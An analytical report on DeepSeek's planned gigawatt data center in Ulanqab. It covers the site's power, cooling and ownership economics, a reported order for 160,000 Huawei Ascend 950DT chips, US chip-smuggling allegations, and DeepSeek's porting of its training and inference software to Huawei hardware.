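The server halls are fairly simple buildings, but their racks have become hard to cool. New halls in Ulanqab can remove more than 80 kilowatts of heat from a single rack, so 833 megawatts of computers would fill roughly 10,000 racks. At that density, operators usually run liquid through plates attached to the chips, because air can't carry the heat away fast enough. Some cooling systems also evaporate water outdoors. Ulanqab is semi-arid, and Goldman Sachs named water supply as a risk to its expansion. Dry coolers avoid this water use but need more electricity in summer.

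Finally, the site needs two networks. One has to be extremely fast and connects the accelerators to each other, so that thousands can work on a single model. The other connects the campus to its users, and Ulanqab already has two fiber cables to Beijing on separate routes for this.

Securing power is usually the slowest part of building a data center. Caixin Global gives 6 to 12 months for building a conventional data center in China, 12 to 24 in the United States and up to 30 in Europe. A modular one in Ulanqab, which workers assemble from factory-made sections, can be ready in 100 days, though that figure probably doesn't apply to a gigawatt site. Power lines, substations and large transformers can take years, and an Alibaba Cloud manager told Caixin that power supply had replaced processors and storage as the bottleneck. DeepSeek had about 17 months between Bloomberg's report and the end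 of 2027, which is enough time to put up the buildings if it already had the land and access to the grid.

### Owning instead of renting

Liang built computing clusters at High-Flyer before DeepSeek existed. The firm spent nearly 200 million yuan on one in 2019 and 1 billion yuan in 2021 on a second with about 10,000 Nvidia A100 accelerators. DeepSeek's move into construction is partly a return to that approach, at a far larger scale.

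The clearest benefit of owning a data center is control. An owner can design the whole site around its own chips and models, and can't lose the space to a bigger customer. Control matters more to DeepSeek than to most companies because much of its reputation comes from fitting software closely to hardware.

The cost saving is smaller and less certain. Huxiu puts the profit margins of computing-center operators at 10 to 20 percent. If an operator keeps 15 percent and DeepSeek could run the same site at the same cost, DeepSeek would pay 85 yuan for computing that rents for 100. But an owner also pays for idle hours, so renting by the hour would be cheaper if DeepSeek used its machines less than 85 percent of the time. Long leases reduce this advantage because tenants pay for idle hours under them too.

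It is hard to predict how busy the machines would be. ChinaVenture reports that High-Flyer's second cluster was occupied more than 96 percent of the time in 2022, but a Tencent Cloud manager said this year that the accelerators in China's AI computing centers run at under 30 percent of capacity on average. The two numbers measure different things, because a chip can be assigned to a job and still spend much of its time waiting for data. Tencent also rents out computing, so it has an interest in making ownership look wasteful. Still, an average that low means many owners have bought far more than they use.

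Idle chips cost much more than expensive electricity. Chinese brokers estimate that a gigawatt AI site costs at least 160 billion yuan in all, or 32 billion a year if the owner spreads the cost over five years. On that estimate, leaving the whole site idle for six days wastes as much money as the owner saves in a year by buying power in Ulanqab instead of northern Hebei. A fast grid connection and steady demand therefore matter more to DeepSeek than another cent off the electricity price.

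Owning also ties up money long before the data center starts running, and the chips lose value as better ones appear. A tenant can leave when the lease ends. Tenants in Ulanqab may also end up paying less, since Goldman Sachs warned that so much new capacity arriving at once could push rents down. If that happened, DeepSeek would own an expensive campus in a city where it could have rented space cheaply.

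This makes the leasing that Bloomberg reported look sensible. DeepSeek could run chips in other companies' data centers while building its own, and later use leases to handle changes in demand. It could also own the chips and rent only the building, which would give it most of the control without having to get a substation built.

### CATL and the batteries

CATL, the world's largest maker of electric-car batteries, was an odd investor to find on the June list. 象先志 (Xiangxianzhi, 2026), an outside contributor to TMTPost, tried to explain its presence in *宁德时代为何挤进了DeepSeek的大名单* on June 4, before the round had closed. The article argued that a company building its own data center has to find, store and stabilize the power itself, a job that a company renting computing leaves to its provider. DeepSeek's Chinese rivals Zhipu and MiniMax mostly rented. DeepSeek meant to build, so it had a use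 for an energy partner, and CATL could get its batteries into DeepSeek's purchasing plans early.

CATL had already been moving into this business. According to Xiangxianzhi, it spent about 4.1 billion yuan on a stake in the parent of Zhongheng Electric, which makes power equipment, and about 6.4 billion to become the largest shareholder in VNET. The argument is also more credible because it appeared eight weeks before Bloomberg reported the campus. CATL then invested about 10 billion yuan more in the autumn, when the campus was already public.

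But Xiangxianzhi quotes neither CATL nor DeepSeek on the motive, and battery sales alone would not justify the investment. If the 290 megawatts of storage from the earlier estimate can run for four hours, the order would bring in about 1.2 billion yuan at 1 yuan per watt-hour, a generous price in China. Only a small fraction of that would be profit, and CATL has reportedly invested 15 billion yuan in DeepSeek.

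CATL's stake in VNET may be the more valuable connection. VNET has a large campus in Ulanqab and signed for another 2 gigawatts there in August, and DeepSeek reportedly wants to lease capacity in the same city. If DeepSeek leased from VNET, CATL could earn money as a part-owner of VNET as well as a supplier. No report has described such a lease. CATL may also have invested in DeepSeek simply because it expected the shares to rise, regardless of any battery sales.

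### One data center or several

The reporting supports only one gigawatt data center, though accounts of DeepSeek's spending often use the plural. Bloomberg described a single new facility in Ulanqab plus leased space, the July job advertisement referred to one gigawatt campus, and no later article on the project names a second location.

The plural "data centers" may have come from the leased halls, or from the many buildings on a gigawatt campus, each of which people might call a data center. DeepSeek may well want more sites eventually, but a second gigawatt is a guess for now. The address of the first site has not been made public.

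## Buying Huawei and Nvidia chips in bulk

Accelerators are the most expensive part of an AI data center, and DeepSeek may find them harder to get than land or electricity. In early September 2026, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek wanted at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, Huawei's newest chip, for its Ulanqab site. They would cost about 40 billion yuan at Huawei's quoted price that month. Huawei can't make that many soon, and DeepSeek is still looking for Nvidia chips as well.

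### The plan for 160,000 chips

*DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei* (Сизов [Dmytro Sizov], 2026) is a Ukrainian translation of Bloomberg's report on DeepSeek's plan to place a large order for Huawei AI chips. People familiar with the plan told Bloomberg that DeepSeek would use the chips to run its models, and that it wanted more of Huawei's best chips than Huawei could make. One of them said DeepSeek had no current plan to train models on the 950DT, although reports in October said it might start by the end of the year. Filling the order could take more than a year. DeepSeek did not reply to Bloomberg, and a Huawei spokesperson had no immediate comment.

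Bloomberg's sources spoke of a confidential deal, but nobody has reported a signed contract, a deposit or a delivery schedule. The Next Web, which also cited Bloomberg, wrote that neither the size of the order nor the chip model was public, so it may have relied on an earlier version of the story. Many later articles repeat the number 160,000 without adding independent evidence.

According to CBINEWS's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026), DeepSeek says a shortage of high-end computing limits how much work its V4-Pro model can handle. It expects to cut the model's price sharply once systems built from Ascend 950 chips arrive in bulk. This is the closest DeepSeek has come to confirming that it plans to use this family of chips in quantity, but it hasn't said how many it will buy.

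The cluster would be larger than any publicly known group of Ascend chips today. A person familiar with Huawei's production told Bloomberg that China might have several clusters of that size by the time DeepSeek's starts running. Western companies already build sites with more than 100,000 accelerators, and their chips are more powerful.

### What the 950DT can do

Inference has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chips process the user's whole request at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the second, called decode, they generate the answer one token at a time, and memory speed usually limits how fast they can do this.

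Huawei sells the same processor in two products with different memory. The 950PR has cheaper, slower memory and handles prefill, while the 950DT has faster memory and handles decode and training. The 950PR costs about a third as much as the 950DT, so a company that only wants to run models would normally buy some of each, but the reports on DeepSeek's order mention only the 950DT.

Eric Xu (2025) announced Huawei's 950DT chip in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech at the company's annual conference. Xu listed 144 gigabytes of memory, a memory speed of 4 terabytes a second, and a computing speed of 1 petaflop (a thousand trillion operations a second) on 8-bit numbers. Huawei lists somewhat lower figures on the product page for the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, the system it builds from these chips. The table compares both sets of figures with those for Nvidia's H200.

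| | 950DT as announced | 950DT on the product page | Nvidia H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 144 GB | 96 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory speed | 4 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 1 petaflop | 0.92 petaflops | about 2 petaflops |
| Links to other chips | 2 TB/s | 1.68 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| Most chips in one system | 8,192 | 1,024 | 8 in a standard server |

The 950DT does about half as much arithmetic per second as the H200, but its memory is nearly as fast, so it comes much closer to matching the H200 in decode than in training or prefill.

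The drop in memory from 144 to 96 gigabytes matters more than the other differences between Huawei's two sets of figures. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would need 12 chips with 144 gigabytes or 17 with 96. The chips also have to store a working record of every conversation in progress, so with less memory they can serve fewer users at a time.

Huawei has a good reason to ship the smaller version first, because the memory in two 144-gigabyte chips is enough for three 96-gigabyte ones. In its analysis of Huawei's production, Epoch AI assumes that all 950DTs shipped in 2026 will have 96 gigabytes. No report specifies which version DeepSeek would get.

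### How thousands of chips become one system

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Each cabinet holds 64 of the 950DT chips, and 16 cabinets form a block of 1,024 chips. The full system that Xu announced has eight blocks, or 8,192 chips in 128 computing cabinets. Another 32 cabinets hold the communications equipment, and the whole system takes up about 1,000 square meters.

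The difficulty is connecting cabinets that are far apart. According to Xu, copper cables carry enough data but can join two cabinets at most, while ordinary optical links reach farther but fail too often. Huawei redesigned the optical parts and added a mechanism that detects a fault in about 100 nanoseconds and switches the data to another path. Xu said the links now reach more than 200 meters and are 100 times as reliable as before.

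The chips communicate through a protocol that Huawei calls UnifiedBus. It lets a chip read another chip's memory directly, without first packing the data for a separate network. Software can then treat the memory of many chips as a single pool.

This suits DeepSeek's models, which consist of many smaller networks called experts and send each token to only a few of them. Operators can spread the experts over many chips, so each chip holds fewer and has more memory left for serving users. The chips then exchange many small messages, and the delay on each message matters more than how much data a link can carry.

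In Nvidia's 72-chip racks, every chip can send data to any other at full speed, even when all of them are sending at once. Epoch AI points out that Huawei can't do this with thousands of chips. In its 8,192-chip system, data going to a distant cabinet passes through shared links that can become congested, so the software has to keep most of the traffic local. Huawei hasn't published the measurements that outsiders would need to judge how well this works.

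This problem is less serious for running models than for training them. A single cabinet with the smaller memory holds about 6.1 terabytes, enough for more than three copies of V4-Pro at one byte per parameter. DeepSeek could serve users from many separate groups of cabinets and rarely send data across the whole system. The 1,024-chip limit on Huawei's product page would then hardly matter. The order would fill about twenty large systems or 157 small ones.

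Xu claimed a full SuperPoD can generate 19.6 million tokens a second. At that rate, 160,000 chips would generate about 33 trillion tokens a day. Xu didn't say which model the figure was based on, and a large model such as V4-Pro would probably run more slowly than whatever Huawei used.

### How many chips Huawei can supply

One of Bloomberg's sources said shortages of memory and other components would limit 2026 production of the 950DT to hundreds of thousands of chips. Epoch AI estimates about 320,000. Of these, 240,000 would use high-bandwidth memory from two Chinese companies, CXMT and the much smaller XMC, and 80,000 would use smuggled foreign memory. Epoch AI calls the smuggling estimate highly speculative.

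DeepSeek's order equals half that total. If DeepSeek wants the 144-gigabyte version, its order would need as much memory as Epoch AI expects Huawei to get from Chinese suppliers for all its 950DTs this year.

Huawei also has larger customers. Dongcha Beating reported in October that Huawei could offer DeepSeek only about 16,000 cards, while the big internet companies were getting between 100,000 and 200,000. It gave no source and didn't specify the chip model, the delivery period, or whether the larger figure was for each company or all of them together. Two SuperPoDs contain 16,384 chips, so DeepSeek's share may be two complete systems, but this is a guess.

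The order of magnitude is believable because the internet companies started buying earlier and have more money. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans to purchase $5.6 billion worth of Huawei's Ascend AI* (2025) reported last December that ByteDance would spend more than 40 billion yuan on Ascend chips in 2026, after buying almost none in 2025. ByteDance would spend as much in one year as DeepSeek's whole order would cost.

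DeepSeek helped create this competition by releasing V4 in April with support for Huawei's chips. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba then approached Huawei about new orders, according to The Manila Times' *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips after DeepSeek* (2026). Tencent and CATL are DeepSeek's largest outside investors, so Tencent is helping fund DeepSeek's chip purchases while competing with it for the same chips.

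Huawei planned to make about 750,000 of the cheaper 950PRs in 2026, as Reuters reported in *China Tech Firms Scramble for Huawei AI Chips after DeepSeek V4 Launch*. These chips are easier to produce because they probably don't use high-bandwidth memory. DeepSeek could use some of them for prefill and save its 950DTs for decode, though no report mentions such a plan.

Even ByteDance can't get enough chips from Huawei. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026), ByteDance will receive 100,000 processors this year from Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller Chinese chipmaker, twice as many as before. Iluvatar has diverted chips meant for its own use.

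To have all 160,000 chips by early 2028, when part of the Ulanqab site is supposed to be running, DeepSeek would need about 11,000 a month from the end of 2026. At that pace, 16,000 chips would be about six weeks' supply. Huawei probably can't deliver 11,000 a month at first, but memory production is growing. The research firm SemiAnalysis, whose figures Epoch AI uses, expects CXMT's monthly capacity for high-bandwidth memory to rise from 30,000 wafers (the silicon discs that chips are cut from) at the end of 2026 to 55,000 a year later. Other Chinese chip designers will want some of the extra memory, and Huawei will need some for newer models.

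DeepSeek has some connections that might help it get memory or chips. Dongcha Beating notes that one of DeepSeek's new investors, Shixi Capital, comes from the chip company GigaDevice, whose chairman also founded CXMT. Nobody has reported that the investment came with a promise of memory or chips.

DeepSeek has also reduced its memory needs. V4.1 Flash, released on September 10, needs a quarter as much high-bandwidth memory as the previous generation, according to *DeepSeek千亿融资落定前夜：钱不是问题，芯片才是* (Securities Times [证券时报], 2026). The saving comes mainly from using less memory to store the working record of conversations. DeepSeek can therefore serve more users with the same number of chips, which makes slow chip deliveries less damaging.

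No report of DeepSeek receiving 950DTs has emerged since October. Liang had told investors that Huawei might start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, which cited two people. Huawei had planned to launch the 950DT in the same quarter. The first chips may have arrived unannounced, since neither company publishes its deliveries.

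### What the order would cost

Two people told Reuters in September that Huawei had raised the 950DT's indicated price above 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), 20 to 50 percent more than it had quoted two months earlier, depending on the contract. Huawei did not respond to Reuters. At 250,000 yuan each, 160,000 cards would cost 40 billion yuan, compared with about 27 to 33 billion at the earlier prices, so the delay may have added 7 to 13 billion yuan to DeepSeek's bill.

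The real cost could be lower if DeepSeek gets a discount for such a large order, or higher if Huawei raises prices again before delivery. The price covers only the accelerator card with its processor and memory. The cabinets, ordinary processors and optical links would cost extra unless Huawei included them in the contract.

Memory is the main cause of the price increase. The United States restricted exports of advanced high-bandwidth memory to China in December 2024, and Chinese chipmakers have since relied more on the grey market, where they pay several times the normal price. Huawei says it designed the 950DT's memory itself but hasn't disclosed who makes it. Older Huawei chips have become more expensive too. The 950PR rose from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000, and the 910C from about 90,000 to more than 110,000.

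Prices may not fall soon. The American memory maker Micron expects shortages to last beyond 2027, according to Guancha's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%*. Reuters reported that Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, had raised its prices. Cambricon told a Chinese newspaper that it had not announced an increase and couldn't predict future prices, but it did not deny quoting higher prices to customers.

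The increase makes the 950DT poor value compared with Nvidia's B300. Epoch AI had assumed a price of about $20,000, at which the 950DT would match a $40,000 B300 in memory speed per dollar. At Huawei's September price, the B300 offers nearly twice as much memory speed and about six times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar. But DeepSeek can't legally buy the B300 because of export controls, so the difference in value is mostly a cost of those controls.

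Liang made a rougher comparison, calculating that four Huawei cards do the work of one Nvidia card and are two years behind it, according to Dongcha Beating. By this ratio, the 160,000 Huawei chips would equal about 40,000 Nvidia chips. At 250,000 yuan per Huawei card, DeepSeek would pay 1 million yuan, or about $149,000, for the equivalent of one Nvidia chip.

Dongcha Beating doesn't name either chip. The Nvidia chip is unlikely to be the H100 from 2022, since two 950DTs match it on paper. The B200, which does about 4.5 petaflops of 8-bit arithmetic, fits better. It came out in late 2024, two years before the 950DT. Liang may also have been comparing older chips, or allowing for Huawei's less mature software. If he meant the H100, he expects the 950DT to deliver only half its advertised performance, and the order would provide much less computing power than 40,000 of Nvidia's current chips.

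### Whether the order would fill the site

The order of 160,000 accelerators is far too small to fill a one-gigawatt site, which could supply each of them with 6.25 kilowatts. Huawei says a 64-chip cabinet uses about 100 kilowatts, or about 1.6 kilowatts per chip, including the cabinet's ordinary processors and other equipment.

The chips would need 2,500 computing cabinets, which would draw about 250 megawatts. Xu's full system also has one communications cabinet for every four computing cabinets, so DeepSeek would need about 625 of those. Huawei doesn't list their power use. If each drew as much as a computing cabinet, which is unlikely, they would add about 63 megawatts. Cooling and other overhead would add another 20 percent, bringing the total to between 300 and 375 megawatts.

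At full load, the order would use roughly a third of the planned gigawatt. Filling the site with 950DTs would take about 430,000 to 530,000 chips, more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to make for all its customers in 2026. TechNode, also citing Bloomberg, reports that the 160,000 chips would provide only part of the site's eventual capacity.

The 160,000 chips need about as much power as DeepSeek could plausibly have at the site by early 2028, which is less than the full gigawatt. By then Huawei would have had a little over a year to deliver them. The rest of the site could later hold newer chips, such as the Ascend 960DT, for which Huawei has reportedly promised DeepSeek much of the early supply.

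DeepSeek could run its first chips in rented space before its new buildings are ready. Two full SuperPoDs could fit in a rented hall in Ulanqab with liquid cooling, and their computing cabinets would draw only about 26 megawatts. If chips arrive much faster than DeepSeek can finish the buildings, it will have to lease more space or leave expensive hardware in storage, losing value.

Liang's ratio also affects the electricity bill. Four 950DTs use about 6.3 kilowatts, while Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell racks use roughly 130 kilowatts, or about 1.8 kilowatts per chip. If four Huawei chips do the work of one Blackwell chip, DeepSeek needs about three and a half times as much electricity for the same work, so it has more to gain from Ulanqab's cheap power than a company that can buy Nvidia's best chips.

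### The search for Nvidia chips

Liang said publicly in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but the embargo on high-end chips, as Securities Times recalled in October. The company now has far more money, but the embargo still limits what it can buy. Dongcha Beating reported the same month that DeepSeek was still looking for more Nvidia chips while it worked more closely with Huawei. This agrees with The Information's report that rising Nvidia prices in China were one reason DeepSeek doubled its funding target.

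DeepSeek wants Nvidia chips mainly for training. Bloomberg's sources said in September that DeepSeek had tried to train earlier models on Huawei chips but had so far relied on Nvidia's for training. A shortage of Nvidia chips could delay its next model, while a delay in the Huawei order would slow its service to users.

DeepSeek has few legal ways to get Nvidia's advanced chips. Although the US loosened its rules on the H200, none had reached China by late April, according to Particle.news' *DeepSeek V4 Fuels Rush by China's Internet Giants for Huawei AI Chips*. The Chinese government is also pressing companies to replace Nvidia products with domestic ones. Since November, DeepSeek has also been unable to freely rent large numbers of advanced chips in other countries.

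### The US allegations

American officials have accused DeepSeek of getting around these restrictions. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek, startup chinesa de IA, monta datacenter bilionário de 1 GW* (2026), a July report on the Ulanqab project, mentioned the accusations. The oldest of those described here was about a year old by then.

In June 2025, a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get restricted chips, and that it had large numbers of H100s. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training V3 on 2,048 H800s.

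The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was developing its next model on several thousand of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which had been smuggled into China. Its unnamed sources said that buyers installed the chips in data centers outside China, then took the servers apart after inspection and shipped them into the country. Nvidia said that it had seen no evidence of such "phantom datacenters" and that the idea seemed "farfetched", but that it would follow up any tip.

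In February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its upcoming model on Blackwell chips, and that the chips were probably in its data center in Inner Mongolia. The official didn't explain how the government knew this or how DeepSeek got the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond. The Chinese embassy in Washington said that Beijing opposed stretching the concept of national security and politicizing trade and technology, but did not say whether the claim was true.

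The government has published no evidence that would let outsiders check the February claim. The claim is plausible, because DeepSeek seems to use computers in Inner Mongolia and has relied on Nvidia for training. But DeepSeek could have trained its models on Nvidia chips bought legally before the restrictions, including its H800s and the A100s that High-Flyer bought in 2021. Nvidia's denials are weak evidence, since confirmed smuggling would strengthen the case for tighter controls on its sales.

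No report gives a number or a budget for the Nvidia chips that DeepSeek still wants. If it buys them through intermediaries in China, the purchases may never become public, and its total chip spending could be well above the 40 billion yuan for the Huawei order.

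## Running and training DeepSeek's models on Huawei chips

DeepSeek's Huawei order makes sense only if its models run well on Huawei's chips. They already do for inference, and on December 1, 2026, DeepSeek published figures from Ascend 950DTs that were running its models for customers. Training is much less certain. DeepSeek tried and failed to train a model on Ascend chips in 2025, according to the Financial Times, and no outlet has reported a success since. It reportedly plans to try again with V5, its next generation of models.

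### Why training is harder to move than inference

An operator can serve a model from many separate groups of chips, and if one group fails, the others take over its users. In training, thousands of chips work on the same model and have to combine their corrections after each step before any can continue, so the whole cluster runs at the speed of its slowest chip or connection.

DeepSeek's models add to the traffic because they send each token to experts on different chips. According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the chips needed about as much time for this communication as for computing. DeepSeek's engineers had the chips do both at once, and reserved 20 of the 132 cores on each Nvidia H800 for moving data. Huawei's chips have different cores and connections, so the engineers have to arrange the work differently on them.

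Huawei's chips may also differ from one another. *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026), a SemiAnalysis report, identifies many variants of the 950PR and 950DT with different numbers of cores, amounts of memory and cache sizes. Only a fraction of the chips and memory stacks meet Huawei's target, so the company sorts both into grades and pairs weaker memory with weaker processors. Some variants may exist only for testing. But if DeepSeek received a mixture, it would have to give the slower chips less work or let the faster ones wait.

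Rounding errors are also more dangerous in training than in inference, where an error can spoil one answer but leaves the model unchanged. A training error enters the parameters, and every later step builds on it, so a run can go wrong after weeks of apparently normal progress. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, which save time and memory but require heavy rounding. It found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up long sums, which caused errors of up to nearly 2 percent in one test. DeepSeek solved this by moving the running total to more precise circuits after every 128 additions. Huawei's chips do arithmetic differently and may need different corrections.

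Large clusters also break down often, even with mature hardware. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia H100s, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Most came from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. After an interruption, the operators have to replace or bypass the faulty part and restart from the last saved copy of the model. A chip that keeps running but returns wrong numbers can do more damage, because the operators may not notice for days.

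DeepSeek first wrote its training code for V3 and V4 to run on Nvidia hardware, which is programmed through Nvidia's CUDA platform. 雷峰网 (Leiphone), in *DeepSeek 开源算子工具大礼包，联手华为昇腾，手撕 CUDA 绑定！* (2026), explains that DeepSeek has to replace every call to Nvidia's mathematics and communication libraries with a Huawei equivalent. The two companies' communication libraries differ in their commands, their speed and how they handle failures. A small mistake in adapting one of them can ruin a training run without producing an error message.

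### A fast start and a failed run in 2025

Huawei decided to support DeepSeek on its cloud service on January 28, 2025, the eve of Chinese New Year, according to a book about Huawei's Ascend chips by Zhejiang University professor Fang Xingdong, cited by STAR Market Daily. By January 30, the two companies had set up and tested more than 3,000 Ascend chips in a data center in southwestern China and were using them to run V3 and R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model.

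In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips after R1's success, and that DeepSeek had tried and failed to train R1's successor, R2, on them. Huawei sent a team of engineers to DeepSeek's office, but even with their help, DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia's chips for training and continued to work with Huawei on inference. According to the newspaper's sources, the problems were the main reason that R2 missed its planned release in May.

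The Financial Times did not say exactly what went wrong. Industry insiders told the newspaper that Chinese chips were less stable than Nvidia's and had slower connections and weaker software, all of which would hurt training more than inference. The attempt is weak evidence about the 950DT, which Huawei hadn't yet launched. But sending engineers was not enough then, so although Huawei engineers are reportedly back in DeepSeek's offices, their presence doesn't guarantee success.

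### Post-training V4 in Shenzhen

Citing a social media post by the Shenzhen government, Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that a research team had post-trained the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips in June 2026. The partners were Huawei, the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, the Shenzhen campus of the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Shenzhen Research Institute of Big Data. Some accounts credit a Huawei-led team, but STAR Market Daily describes the project team as the Loop Area Institute's, with Huawei as a partner. DeepSeek had no reported involvement, and the team did not need its help because anyone can download its models.

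The team adjusted all of the model's parameters, whereas many projects save computing by freezing most of a model and training a small addition. Full training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the chips have to store the parameters, the corrections to them and a record of earlier corrections. V4-Pro would need about 26 terabytes to train this way, compared with 1.6 terabytes to run at one byte per parameter. The team therefore had to split the model across chips that exchanged corrections throughout the run, which was a demanding test of Huawei's connections and software.

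Feng reports that the team finished the run but gives no other results, such as how long it took, how fast the chips worked, how often they failed or whether the model improved.

A post-training run is much easier to finish than a pretraining run. Post-training starts with a working model, makes fairly small changes and usually takes a small share of the total computing. Pretraining starts from random weights and has to stay stable for weeks or months on far more chips. V3, which is less than half the size of V4-Pro, took 2.66 million H800 hours to pretrain. The same run would take 111 days on 1,000 910Cs, even if each one matched an H800. A cluster that can post-train V4-Pro could still be much too small and unreliable to pretrain it.

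### TileLang and the Ascend components

On September 30, 2026, DeepSeek released Ascend versions of the basic software it uses on Nvidia's chips. The most important part is TileLang, a language for writing kernels. A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices. With a bad kernel, a fast chip spends most of its time waiting for data. In Leiphone's rough illustration, a chip reaches 20 percent of its potential speed with a bad kernel and more than 95 percent with a good one.

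Programmers used to have three imperfect options. They could write kernels by hand in CUDA, which gives the best speed but takes weeks and ties the code to Nvidia. They could use a chipmaker's ready-made kernels, which are fast but hard to change when a model needs a new operation. Or they could write in a simpler language such as OpenAI's Triton, but then the speed depended on its compiler, the program that translates code into chip instructions.

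TileLang is named after tiles, the small blocks into which it divides a large matrix. For example, if a chip multiplies two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices using 128 by 128 tiles, the result has 1,024 tiles, which the chip can divide among its cores. Each core can use a number 128 times after loading it into its fast local memory, which greatly reduces traffic to the slower main memory.

In TileLang, the programmer chooses the tile size, which level of memory holds the tiles, how the cores share the work and how many tiles to load in advance. The compiler generates the detailed instructions for moving data and synchronizing the cores. According to Leiphone, a matrix multiplication that takes more than 500 lines of code in CUDA takes just over 30 in TileLang.

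TileLang can serve several makers' chips because its compiler separates chip-specific code from general code. The chip-specific code produces Nvidia's matrix instructions for Nvidia chips and Ascend C, Huawei's low-level language, for Huawei chips. Supporting another chip requires only new chip-specific code. A team at Peking University started the project, building on an older open-source compiler called TVM, and DeepSeek then developed it for production use. Nvidia's chips have the most complete support. AMD's and Apple's chips and the Ascend 950 also have official support, while outside projects cover chips from several smaller Chinese makers.

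Programmers still choose tile sizes and memory levels, and the best choices depend on the chip, so the same code won't necessarily run equally fast everywhere, although Leiphone suggests it does. Leiphone's speed comparisons, in which TileLang beats Triton and matches Nvidia's own libraries, come from Nvidia's H100. Leiphone also mentions good results on an AMD chip but gives none for Ascend.

DeepSeek released five other components with TileLang, and their purposes show how much of its software it has moved.

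| Component | What it does |
|---|---|
| DeepGEMM | Multiplies matrices |
| DeepEP | Moves data between chips, including tokens on their way to experts |
| FlashMLA | Lets a model pick out the relevant parts of a long text |
| TileKernels | Handles simpler calculations and memory operations |
| DeepSelect | Filters data efficiently |

In an announcement that *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件* (DoNews, 2026) reproduced almost in full, DeepSeek says that TileLang handled most of the kernels in V4's training and that every TileLang kernel it uses in training now has a fast Ascend version. A company that wanted Huawei's chips only for inference would have little reason to do this work. This work is the best public evidence that DeepSeek is serious about training on them, because it comes from DeepSeek and anyone can inspect the code.

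DeepSeek also said that the components came close to the hardware's limits in several important tests, but it gave no numbers in the announcement and did not say that it had trained a large model with them. Kernels that are fast and correct when run individually can still fail when run together on thousands of chips.

The announcement was unusually direct about Huawei's role. *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*, by 龙 (Long Yue), quotes passages in which DeepSeek thanks Huawei for its unreserved support and says the two companies worked together on a system of 128 Ascend 950 chips. Two of Huawei's standard cabinets hold 128 chips, and Xu had said copper cables could join at most two cabinets. The design may therefore avoid the optical links that Huawei needs for larger systems, although neither company has given this as the reason for the design.

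### DeepInfer and the first production figures

Each kernel handles a single operation, and an inference framework organizes kernels into a service that accepts requests, groups them, runs the model and returns the answers. DeepSeek released its own framework, DeepInfer, on October 20. It plans to publish the inference code for future models through the same project (TechNode, *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips*, 2026). For now, DeepInfer runs only V4.1 Flash (Riley, *DeepSeek open-sources DeepInfer, the inference framework behind its production services*, 2026).

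DeepInfer reduces computation in several ways. A small draft model proposes five tokens at a time, and the main model checks the most likely ones together, which is faster than generating them one by one. DeepInfer predicts which proposals will fail, so it checks about 30 percent fewer. DeepSeek estimates this raises total output by 4 to 7 percent. Another technique nearly halves the work of processing a prompt by running only its last 128 tokens through some of the model's layers.

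In October, Huawei's Ascend chips were still secondary to Nvidia's. All the published speed tests ran on Nvidia hardware, and so did two features that make the model give exactly the same output each time. Repeatable results help engineers tell a faulty chip from a fault in the code, so not having these features on Ascend would be a bigger handicap in training than in inference.

DeepInfer supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips but not the older Hopper generation, which includes the H800s that DeepSeek is known to have. If DeepInfer runs DeepSeek's main service, as the company says, DeepSeek probably uses a lot of Blackwell chips, which nobody can legally sell to it without a US license. That is consistent with the American smuggling allegations, but also with DeepSeek renting chips abroad before the November rule. DeepSeek may also keep separate software for its older chips.

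The Ascend figures came on December 1, when DeepSeek released the code it uses to run V4.1 Flash on the 950DT. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) describes them as a two-hour snapshot of DeepSeek's own service. Phoenix gives the most detailed list and the machine type, UBL128, which appears to be the 128-chip system DeepSeek developed with Huawei.

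| Measure | DeepSeek's figure |
|---|---|
| Average length of a request | 98,440 tokens |
| Share of input already in the cache | 97.2% |
| Median wait for the first token | 0.277 seconds |
| Output speed for each request | 137.9 tokens a second |
| New input that one chip can process | 26,030 tokens a second |
| Revenue per chip, at off-peak prices | 117.9 yuan an hour |

A request as long as a novel can take only a quarter of a second because most of its text is a cache hit, meaning that DeepSeek has already processed it and saved the result. This happens, for example, when a coding agent sends the same files again at every step. Only about 2,800 tokens of the average request were new. At the speed in the table, one chip would take about a tenth of a second to process those tokens, but almost four seconds to process the whole request.

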